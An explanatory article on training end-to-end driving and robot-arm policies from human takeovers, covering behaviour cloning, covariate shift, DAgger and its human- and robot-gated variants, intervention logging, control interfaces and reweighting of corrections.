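# Training end-to-end robots and vehicles on human interventions

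## What is an end-to-end controller, and why are recordings of good driving not enough to train it?

An end-to-end controller, or end-to-end policy, is a learned model that maps sensor input, mainly camera images, to control commands or a short planned path, without hand-written driving or motion rules in between. A policy may steer a car or move a robot arm. A person often watches the machine and steps in when it errs, and developers can train the next version of the policy on recordings of these interventions. This helps address a weakness of the more obvious method, which is to train a network to copy recordings of people driving well.

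The older way of building a self-driving car uses a chain of separately engineered modules. Usually, one module detects objects, another predicts where they will move, a third plans a path and a controller follows it (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Engineers can debug each module separately, but they also have to write rules for situations that occur once in a million kilometres. An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with a single network that is trained as a whole.

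### From a camera frame to a command

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an NVIDIA network that steers a car using single frames from one camera behind the windscreen. The first layer rescales the pixel values. Five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, then turn the pixels into features such as the outline of the road. The network learned these features from steering data alone, without anyone labelling road outlines. Three more layers combine the features into a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Zero means straight ahead, negative values mean left and positive values mean right, so a left-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres gives −0.005. The car steers accordingly, and the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, is taken from its new position.

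A controller for a robot arm works in much the same way, but with more inputs and outputs. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot or vehicle actions. This VLA receives camera images, an instruction (say, to put a cup on a shelf) and the gripper's current position and orientation. It outputs an action chunk, a short series of future gripper movements, each measured from where the gripper is now. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares the VLA with a closely related type of model that predicts the next few camera images along with the actions.

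Driving models have also moved from single commands to paths. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short written rationale, and then produces a path of 64 waypoints at ten per second, or about six seconds of driving. The model encodes the path as an acceleration and a curvature for every step. Curvature is 1/r, the same quantity used in 2016. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that a later version, 1.5, keeps the architecture and adds reinforcement learning to make the rationale and the path agree. Other designs differ mainly in the last step. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists models that output text commands such as "turn left", output steering and throttle values directly, or choose among candidate paths.

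### Training by copying

Behaviour cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The recording consists of N pairs, each with an observation oᵢ (a camera frame) and the action aᵢ that the person took at that moment. Write f(oᵢ; θ) for the network's output on that frame, where θ stands for all its adjustable weights. For a steering network the usual loss is the mean squared error:

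L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ( f(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ )²

Training adjusts θ until L is small. Bojarski and colleagues used this loss on about 72 hours of driving. When the output is a path, the loss compares the predicted positions with the logged ones. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that this kind of cloning is still the most common way to train end-to-end driving policies.

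*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described an early end-to-end controller, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 1,217 inputs, most of them from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range finder, a hidden layer of 29 units, and 45 output units, each representing a different sharpness of turn. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes for which the correct turn was known, then drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. In Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network instead learned to match a person's steering while they drove the van for about five minutes, after which it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

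### Drifting out of the data

Suppose the recorded driver always kept within 20 centimetres of the lane centre. The trained policy steers slightly too weakly in a bend, and the car ends up 40 centimetres to the right. The lane markings now appear in a part of the image where no training frame had them. The loss L never included such a frame, so nothing in training specified what the network should output for it. The car may steer back, or it may hold its course, and then the next frame is even less like the training data. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions lead it into is called covariate shift. A better human driver makes the problem worse in one respect, because a recording of flawless lane-keeping contains no examples of returning to the centre.

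Pomerleau wrote in the first ALVINN report, in 1989, that the network needs examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. In later work, Pomerleau created these examples artificially. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and changed the steering label to suit the new position. Bojarski and colleagues did something similar in 2016, using extra cameras to the left and right and software that shifted and rotated the views. They set each label to the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. They wrote that without such images the car would slowly drift off the road.

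Artificial recovery data works, but only for the errors that somebody thought of. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test in which a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off it. The training images covered sideways shifts but not rotations, and the engineers suspected that the robot could not recover when it pointed in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images, it stayed on the path. By 2020, a later version of the network could steer on highways for an average of about 500 kilometres before a person had to take over, though by then it output a path for a separate controller to follow.

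The cleanest physical comparison comes from a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track. In *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues trained a camera-based policy to imitate an expert, which was an optimal control algorithm with much more expensive sensors. With 6,000 to 12,000 samples of the expert's driving, the policy got through only 51 to 69 per cent of a one-minute run on average. With the same amounts of data, part of it from situations that the learner had driven into, it completed every run. A policy trained on only 3,000 samples of pure expert driving also completed its runs, but at 5 metres per second, while the others reached about 6. Each figure comes from three trials on one small oval track. Still, the gap is large, and it appears at the higher speeds, where mistakes are hardest to correct.

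Larger models still have this problem. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested SimLingo, a widely used camera-based driving model, in a simulator and found that it came much closer to collisions, measured by the time left before impact, than the driving in its training data did. The simulator could reveal this because it allows closed-loop evaluation, in which the policy's actions change what it receives next. In an open-loop test, engineers compare the policy's outputs with a fixed recording, in which the car stays on course whatever the policy outputs. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats a low loss on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability, and *LaWanle* (2026) notes that one popular open-loop measure rewards a model for simply extending the car's current motion.

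Some of these failures have a more mundane cause than covariate shift. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* points to waypoints that lie close to the logged ones but form a path that a real controller can hardly follow. More recovery data would not obviously fix this.

### How fast errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on the damage. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. J(expert) is the expected total cost when the expert acts throughout, and J(learner) is the expected total when the policy does. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. For behaviour cloning, a result from a year earlier by two of the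 three then gives:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because the chances of a mistake over T steps add up to at most Tε, and one mistake can put the policy in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.

The second bound concerns a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and stays in control.

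With T = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions per second) and ε = 0.001, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. The second, with u = 1, allows 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Both are upper limits. The extra cost reaches the full 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, giving a one-in-ten chance of going wrong immediately and then incurring the maximum cost at all 100 steps. If the same errors are spread evenly over the run, the worst total is about 5. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with T², but driving on an ordinary road need not be one of them.

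The hundredfold gap also depends on two assumptions. The first is that ε is the same in both cases, although the situations a half-trained policy gets into may well be harder to learn than the expert's. The second is that the expert can correct a mistake quickly. That is easy when the car is half a metre off the lane centre, but may be impossible when it has pulled out in front of a lorry. If the expert cannot recover at all, u can be as large as T, and the second bound rises back to 10.

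Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more heavily the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They showed that, for a deterministic expert and a policy that applies the same rule at every step, recordings alone can keep the growth in error to order T, and that querying the expert during learning cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Their result requires that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. They also expect interactive training to have real benefits in practice that this kind of theory is too coarse to capture.

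In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that the favourable results do not carry over to steering, because they depend on matching the expert in a sense that is possible for discrete choices, such as the next word, but not for a steering angle. They construct systems with continuous actions in which disturbances die away by themselves, yet the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator still grows exponentially in T. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids this in the worst case. They offer three practical remedies: executing actions in chunks, generating actions by gradually refining random noise (a diffusion policy), or collecting expert data with enough spread. The first two are already common in robot learning. T² is therefore a poor predictor of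 how any particular cloned car will behave, and the case for training on the policy's own situations rests more on experiments like the dirt track than on the bound.

### What an intervention supplies

An intervention is any act by which a supervising person changes what the machine is doing, including stopping it. In a takeover, the person controls the machine for a time, and their actions are called a correction when used as training data. Because the policy's own driving produced the situation, the camera frames show what the recordings missed, and the correction shows a way to recover. The engineers whose robot wandered off its path had to guess which kind of error their data lacked, whereas a person at the controls would have recorded it just by steering back.

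Takeovers also reveal gaps in the training data that are unrelated to drift. Bojarski and colleagues recount that NVIDIA prepared a demonstration in Las Vegas during a rainy spell. The car drove worse once the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the organisers changed the fencing. New data from the site fixed both faults. A supervisor can correct the car without knowing whether the sun or an earlier steering error caused the mistake.

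Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects expert actions for the situations the policy reaches and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. *RoG-DAgger* reports that driving versions of the method typically take the expert's actions from around takeovers. The order-T bound requires a low error rate across all the situations the policy reaches, but takeovers cover only those in which somebody reacted. *LaWanle* finds that most further training of end-to-end driving models after the initial cloning still uses logged situations, so DAgger has not displaced copying.

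Corrections of this kind require a person who can step in. Under supervised autonomy, the machine controls the task, and a person must watch and intervene when needed. For road vehicles, the common scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and comes from SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 4, the system drives without a supervisor within a defined area or set of conditions, and must stop safely by itself if something fails.

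Everyday descriptions of the most capable supervised systems often blur the SAE levels. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a system in which the driver enters a destination and the car handles steering, braking, lane choice and junctions for the whole trip, while the driver monitors it and stays ready to take control. The industry calls such systems "L2++", which is not an SAE level. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast them with Waymo's Level 4 taxi service. The level depends on who has to watch the road, so a car that completes nearly every trip without intervention is still at Level 2 if its driver must be ready to take over. A safety argument for that car therefore has to cover the driver's attention as well as the network's driving.

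## Who decides when a person takes over, and what is recorded?

A driver who grabs the steering wheel decides alone when to intervene. Researchers have also tried systems that randomly select whether the person or the machine acts at each moment, and others in which the machine signals for help. The method determines how closely a person has to watch. It also affects the training data, because people steer differently when the machine does not respond to them.

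### Labels without control

In Ross and colleagues' original DAgger, the machine carries out the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, chosen at random at each time step. β shrinks from one round of training to the next. Whichever action the machine carries out, the expert's action becomes the training label for that frame. The expert therefore has to steer all the time, even after β reaches zero and their steering no longer moves the machine.

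In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used a human pilot's joystick commands to train a 420-gram drone to dodge trees. The policy flew while the pilot watched the camera images and moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight. The pilot could easily choose which way to turn, but often turned too hard because the drone did not respond to the joystick. The labels also came late, since the pilot had to react to whatever the drone did next. To correct the oversteering, the team drew a line on the screen showing roughly where the joystick command would have taken the drone. To correct the delay, they let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. In an indoor test among fake trees, at 0.35 metres per second, the pilot no longer had to step in once the policy had been through three rounds of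 training.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that partial control also causes problems. If the coin toss lets the car carry out only some of the person's commands, the car seems to respond late, an effect the paper calls perceived actuator lag. Suppose the driver turns slightly left to avoid a parked car, but the policy steers straight for most of the next few steps. The car moves left less than the driver expected, so the driver turns further. The training data now contains that exaggerated angle as the correct answer for that frame. Aircraft pilots are known to overcorrect in a similar way, sometimes until the aircraft oscillates.

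In Kelly and colleagues' simulated driving test, β started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the person's actions reached the car less than half the time. DAgger's learning became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect the labels had got worse but did not measure label quality directly, so the lag explanation is plausible but unproven.

### The person decides

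In a human-gated takeover, the person decides when control changes hands. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the policy drive until the person sees trouble, takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. At each step,

executed action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action),

where g is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Because g stays at 1 for as long as the person wants, the car responds to every movement of the wheel. Only the person's actions during takeovers enter the training set.

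The method requires a person to watch continuously, and Kelly and colleagues note that it does not suit tasks in which that person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

They also used the takeovers to work out when the policy should not be trusted. Their policy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained to do the same job, and they call the spread of the networks' outputs "doubt". The software logged the doubt at each takeover. The threshold τ, above which the policy should not be trusted, is the mean of the last quarter of these entries, which come from policies most like the finished one. With 40 takeovers in the log, τ would be the average doubt at the last ten.

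Kelly and colleagues tested τ by starting the finished policy in simulation from broadly similar positions on either side of the threshold. The policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when started below τ, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12 departures when started above it. They used the threshold only to assess the trained policy, and left switching to a more cautious controller when doubt is high for later work. The threshold also depends on the person's timing, since a driver who habitually takes over late will log doubt values after the situation has become more dangerous.

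### The machine asks

In a robot-gated takeover, the machine decides when control switches between it and a person. It must compute some quantity at every moment and signal for help when that quantity crosses a threshold.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which uses a second network to predict when the driving policy will steer wrongly. Steering is measured from −1 to 1, and a frame counts as unsafe if the policy's steering differs from the reference driver's by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025). Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that roughly a fifth of the initial training frames would be unsafe. On the road, the second network predicts whether a frame is unsafe from camera features alone. When it predicts "unsafe", the reference driver takes over, and only those frames go into the next round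 of training.

In a racing simulator, a cloned policy with this monitor handed control to a reference driver 7.1 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.8 per cent in traffic, and it drove the test tracks without failure. The share fell with further training. At 10.8 per cent, a person would drive for about six and a half minutes per hour. The reference driver was a rule-based program that could take over instantly, and Zhang and Cho measured its share of the time rather than the number of interruptions. A human driver would need some warning, and Zhang and Cho got similar results when they tried predicting errors one second ahead.

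A fixed limit on steering error is too strict on an open road and too loose next to a wall, as Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out. Their policy may act only if two conditions hold:

(ā − a\*)² ≤ τ  and  σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the average output of an ensemble, a\* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance among the networks, and τ and χ are thresholds (this τ is a limit on error, unlike the one in HG-DAgger). Suppose five networks output steering values of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.00004. If they output −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.08. An expert who steers 0.10 would match the average in both cases, but only by luck in the second.

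Menda and colleagues found this kind of lucky agreement when a policy balanced a simulated pendulum. The error condition alone let the policy act in scattered and often dangerous states. In a second simulation, with a running robot, using the variance condition alone produced a better policy than using the error condition alone, for the same loss of performance during training.

The experts in both tests were programs, so the results don't measure human workload. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert in this method as supplying an action at every time step, so a person would have to steer constantly, as in the original DAgger. Dropping the error condition avoids this, but χ must still be chosen. Menda and colleagues offer no method for that, although HG-DAgger's log of takeovers provides one way to choose it.

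Variance has a blind spot of its own. A robot threading a ring onto a peg may have seen the same position many times and still fail, because the task leaves so little room for error. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine novelty, again measured by the variance of an ensemble, with an estimate of risk:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will complete the task after taking action a in situation s, with later success counting for less. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

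The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly, by stating how often the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold sits at the 99th percentile of the values seen so far. In a simulated peg task, the robot asked for help because of novelty at 1.15 per cent of time steps and because of risk at 0.79 per cent. Each rate was close to the budget, so the total was nearly double it.

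After training on this task, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, against 57 for HG-DAgger, 24 for SafeDAgger and 48 for LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger that asks for longer periods of help. Whether it saved human effort depends on what an interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in changing control and I is the number of actions the person performs per takeover. In training, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful episode. HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 and 20.3, and SafeDAgger 3.89 and 19.8. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger once a change of control costs more than about 8 time steps, but it beats HG-DAgger only above about 38. The formula leaves out time spent watching, which is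 HG-DAgger's main cost.

A study with ten participants did include it. Each person supervised three simulated robots. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots the whole time instead of playing.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
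| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | n/a | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

Letting the robot decide when a person takes over is clearly not enough by itself, since SafeDAgger interrupted people twice as often as they chose to intervene themselves and got less done. The study was small and its tasks were simulated. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

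### Few supervisors, many robots

With a large fleet, several robots may need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays for a minimum time, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if somebody is free. In the paper's preferred version, robots that are stuck come first, then uncertain robots, then those likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, stuck robots wait instead, because freeing a robot whose policy is still poor produces no training data, while steering another robot does.

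They judge the result by the return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

for M supervisors and N robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It did less well when the task was to turn a cube in a robot hand. The policy was still so poor that freeing stuck robots mostly gave them another chance to drop the cube.

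The simulated supervisors were programs too, and the model assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots without delay. That sets L to zero, although the comparison between ThriftyDAgger and the methods it was compared with depends heavily on L. With two people and four real arms pushing blocks, the advantage shrank to a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy learns to be uncertain between them and asks for help it does not need.

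### Correcting before the error

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) leave the decision to take over with the person but show them what the robot is about to do. Their system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), works with policies that plan 30 movements (1.5 seconds) at a time and replan every half second. A headset displays the gripper's planned path in the real workspace. For example, if the path heads for the pot when the gripper hasn't yet picked up the carrot, the operator takes over before the robot makes the mistake.

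With one type of policy, PHIL averaged 70.3 per cent success over four tasks, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger. But PHIL also trains differently, by teaching the policy to prefer the correction to the plan it replaced. The preview alone did not reliably improve success. When Jiang and colleagues used ordinary imitation for both kinds of correction, early takeovers did better on two tasks, worse on one and the same on another. Each figure comes from 25 trials, and on one of the two better tasks the gain was one extra success.

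Early takeovers cut needless recovery movements, in which the robot backs up or retries although nothing has gone wrong, to about a tenth. But a correction made before an error cannot show the robot how to recover from one. With ordinary imitation, a mix of two early and three late episodes beat either kind alone on all four tasks. With PHIL's own training method, the same mix succeeded only 0 to 20 per cent of the time, so it is important to know which kind of correction a recording contains.

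### What a log should contain

HG-DAgger needs little more than the camera or sensor readings during a takeover, the person's actions and the doubt at the start. Other uses need more, and nobody can reconstruct most of it afterwards. A useful log holds:

- **Sensor data from before, during and after the takeover.** The seconds of machine behaviour just before a person took over, known as the pre-intervention segment, show how the trouble developed. The seconds afterwards show whether the correction solved it.
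- **The machine's unexecuted plan.** This is what the policy would have done if nobody had intervened, and the software has to keep running the policy during the takeover to get it.
- **The person's actions**, on the same clock as the sensor data and in a form that can be converted to the policy's own outputs.
- **The time of each handover in both directions**, together with who started it and any doubt or risk score at that moment.

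PHIL has to keep recording after the operator returns control. Suppose a takeover lasts two seconds and begins just as the policy produces a plan. The policy produces four plans in that time, one every half second. PHIL treats the last one as acceptable, because the operator let go after seeing it, and pairs each of the other three with the robot's next 1.5 seconds of actual movement. The third plan appears one second into the takeover, so its matching movement ends half a second after the operator lets go.

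ThriftyDAgger also keeps the stretches in which the robot acted alone, because its risk estimate must be trained on them. A log that starts when the person touches the controls could not be used for this training.

### The controls in the person's hands

None of these experiments compared two sets of controls on the same task, so the evidence on how an interface affects corrections is indirect. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the person drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals while a safety driver monitored the car. The person took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button, so the takeover and the first correction were a single movement. A wheel also gives the person a familiar way to choose how sharply to turn, which the drone pilot's joystick did not. Supervisors of the block-pushing robots chose one of four fixed pushes on a keyboard, so they didn't have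 to judge how large a correction to make. This produces clean labels, but it only works for tasks simple enough to control with four keys.

Robot arms are harder to control because the person has to manage position and orientation in three dimensions. A 3D mouse is a sprung knob that the operator pushes and twists, usually to set the gripper's speed. It returns to the centre when released, so it is always ready for a takeover, but the operator has to judge speeds instead of placing the gripper directly. A leader arm is a copy of the robot arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot follows its joint angles. This suits natural, coordinated movements, but the leader may be in a different pose from the robot at the moment of takeover. Unless the software lines them up first, the robot will jerk towards the leader's pose and the log will record the jerk as a correction.

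PHIL avoids this by treating the hand controller's position at takeover as the gripper's current position and passing on only the movements that follow. The operator holds a trigger to keep control and releases it to give control back. The headset helps the operator judge how far away a planned path is. This is difficult on a flat screen, and an operator who misjudges the distance may correct a movement that would have succeeded.

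## How are corrections used as examples to imitate?

The simplest way to use a correction is to add it to the recordings and clone it like any other human driving. DAgger does this for every situation the policy reaches, and it has a theoretical guarantee. Takeovers supply less data than that guarantee assumes. They are also rare, so ordinary driving can easily outweigh them in training.

### DAgger step by step

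Ross and colleagues set out the method as a loop:

1. The expert does the task. Store each situation s with the expert's action a\* in a dataset D.
2. Train a policy on D.
3. Run the policy. In early rounds, the expert may carry out some of the actions.
4. Record the expert's action for every situation the run reached.
5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
6. Return to step 2. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

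Step 2 can use the same squared-error loss as behaviour cloning, averaged over all the pairs in D. This loss is a proxy for the outcomes that matter, such as crashes, which the training data may not record.

The guarantee depends on a quantity called regret. Let πᵢ be the policy in round i, and let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of any policy π in the situations that round i reached. Then

regret = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

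The first term measures each policy's loss in the situations it reached itself. The second is the loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight using the data from all N rounds. Retraining on all the data so far is called Follow-The-Leader, and for suitable losses its regret shrinks towards zero as N grows. The policies' average loss then comes close to that of the best single policy, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. That policy makes few errors in the situations it reaches itself, as the order-T error bound requires.

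Suppose each policy learned only from the latest round of data. A policy that drifts right produces frames from the right-hand side of the lane, all labeled "steer left". The next policy, trained only on those frames, may steer left everywhere and drift off on the other side, and the round after that may reverse the error again. Training on the data from every round dampens these swings. By the tenth round, new frames make up only about a tenth of the dataset, so the policy changes little, and the situations it reaches next resemble the ones it has just trained on.

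Ross and colleagues saw some of this instability in the video game Super Mario Bros. when they tested an older method called SEARN at a setting that replaces the policy each round with one trained only on the latest data. The same setting did about as well as DAgger on a handwriting task, where the policy's output affected only a small part of its next input, the letter it had just read.

In another game, Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. Cloning more of the person's laps did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly identical. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 frames per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

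The proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The linear controllers in these games meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to T, whereas robot experiments often stop after three to five. If no single policy can match the expert in all the situations, the loss stays high no matter how many rounds there are.

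### Labelling only the takeovers

HG-DAgger keeps the loop but changes step 4 so that a frame enters the dataset D only while the person has control. The regret argument still applies to those frames, but they are no longer a fair sample of the policy's own driving. Frames where the person chose only to watch get no new label, and later frames in a takeover show where the person drove the car, which may be somewhere the policy would never have reached.

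The policy's overall error rate can be split into two parts:

ε = p × ε(takeover) + (1 − p) × ε(rest),

where p is the share of the policy's situations in which the person would take over. Say p is 5 per cent, and training cuts the error rate there from 0.2 to 0.02. That lowers ε by 0.009. If the same training raises the error rate everywhere else by just 0.01, ε goes up by 0.0095 and the gain is gone. DAgger's labels would reveal this, but HG-DAgger's would not, unless the new errors were bad enough to make somebody take over.

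Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger by having a car weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane, one-way road. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from the nearest car in each lane, so it was not an end-to-end controller. All the methods compared started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and each of five further rounds added about 2,000 more. HG-DAgger needed fewer in the last round because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations.

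In simulation, over eight fixed layouts of cars, HG-DAgger's rates of collision and road departure fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or behaviour cloning. The researchers then repeated the test with a real car, although the obstacles were still simulated:

| Method | Collisions | Per km | Road departures | Per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 5.84 |
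| DAgger | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. If the HG-DAgger car drove a similar distance, a true rate of up to about three collisions per kilometre would be compatible with seeing none. The table does suggest that cloning alone was worse at staying on the road. DAgger and HG-DAgger differ by only one collision and one departure, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result mainly as a reason for further testing. HG-DAgger's steering was 21 per cent closer to the human driver's than DAgger's, by a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs.

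### Choosing the frames that matter

Labelling everything can make a policy worse in city traffic. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020), Prakash, Behl and colleagues trained a camera-based policy among dense traffic and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. They started with 10 hours of expert driving, and each round added about 15 hours of the policy's own driving, labelled by the expert. With plain DAgger, the policy got worse by the third round. Most of the new frames showed easy driving, such as going straight in a lane, so rare events like a pedestrian stepping out made up too little of the data.

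To fix this, they kept only critical states, meaning frames in which the policy's braking differed from the expert's by more than a set threshold. This retained about two of the 15 hours in the first round, and less as the policy improved. They also capped the dataset, which they call a replay buffer, at 10 hours, so new critical frames replaced randomly chosen frames of the original expert driving.

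| Success rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar town and weather** | | | |
| DAgger | 46 | 46 | 36 |
| Critical states | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Critical states and replay buffer | 47 | 60 | 58 |
| **New weather** | | | |
| DAgger | 41 | 39 | 38 |
| Critical states | 25 | 47 | 27 |
| Critical states and replay buffer | 26 | 47 | 54 |

Braking error may not be the best criterion for selecting frames. Prakash and colleagues compared it with several others in four combinations of town and weather. On average, selecting by braking error gave a success rate of 41.5 per cent, and keeping junctions and turns gave 40.5. Repeated tests of a single policy often varied by more than this one-point difference. Selecting frames in which the policy was uncertain gave 31 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the starting policy. Uncertainty may therefore also be a poor signal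 for robot-gated systems that use it to decide when to ask for help.

A human supervisor makes a similar selection simply by deciding when to take over, and doesn't have to label the other 13 hours first.

### Giving corrections more weight

Deleting ordinary frames makes corrections a larger share of the data. Reweighting does the same without deleting anything. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 frames, of which 500 are corrections. In the ordinary loss every frame counts equally, so corrections have 5 per cent of the total weight. To raise their share to 50 per cent, multiply each frame's loss by

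w = desired share of its class / actual share of its class.

Each correction gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and every other frame gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.526. The total weight is unchanged, since 500 × 10 + 9,500 × 0.526 is about 10,000.

The weights change which trade-offs training makes between corrections and ordinary frames. For example, an adjustment to the network might lower the average error on corrections by 0.01 but raise it on ordinary frames by 0.001. Without weights, the loss changes by −0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.001 = +0.00045, so training does not make the adjustment. With weights that give the two groups equal shares of the loss, the change is −0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.001 = −0.0045, so training makes the adjustment.

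Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, call their version Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). Each training step takes half of its frames from takeovers and half from everything else, which on average has the same effect as the weights above. They reason that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, where a small error ruins the attempt, so the timing of a takeover marks a frame as important. IWR also keeps the robot's own successful movements, which HG-DAgger discards. Without them, they argue, the retrained policy may behave quite differently from the old one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has yet corrected it.

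The tests used simulated robot arms that received the positions of objects instead of images. Each policy began with 30 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of takeovers. When the task was threading a rod through a ring, success rose from 58 per cent to 87 per cent with IWR and 75 per cent with HG-DAgger. Training on a similar number of extra frames from complete demonstrations gave 77 per cent. On the coffee task, with three operators, success rose from 52 per cent to 88 per cent with IWR, 70 per cent with HG-DAgger and 65 per cent with extra demonstrations.

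These figures reflect both the training method and the quality of the data, because a better policy also collects better data in the next round. To separate the two effects, Mandlekar and colleagues trained each method on the others' final datasets. On the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, HG-DAgger's own training gave 75 per cent, keeping the robot's frames without weighting gave 80, and IWR gave 87. On IWR's data, they gave 81, 86 and 87. Keeping the robot's frames added 3 to 5 points across all three threading datasets, and weighting added a further 1 to 10.

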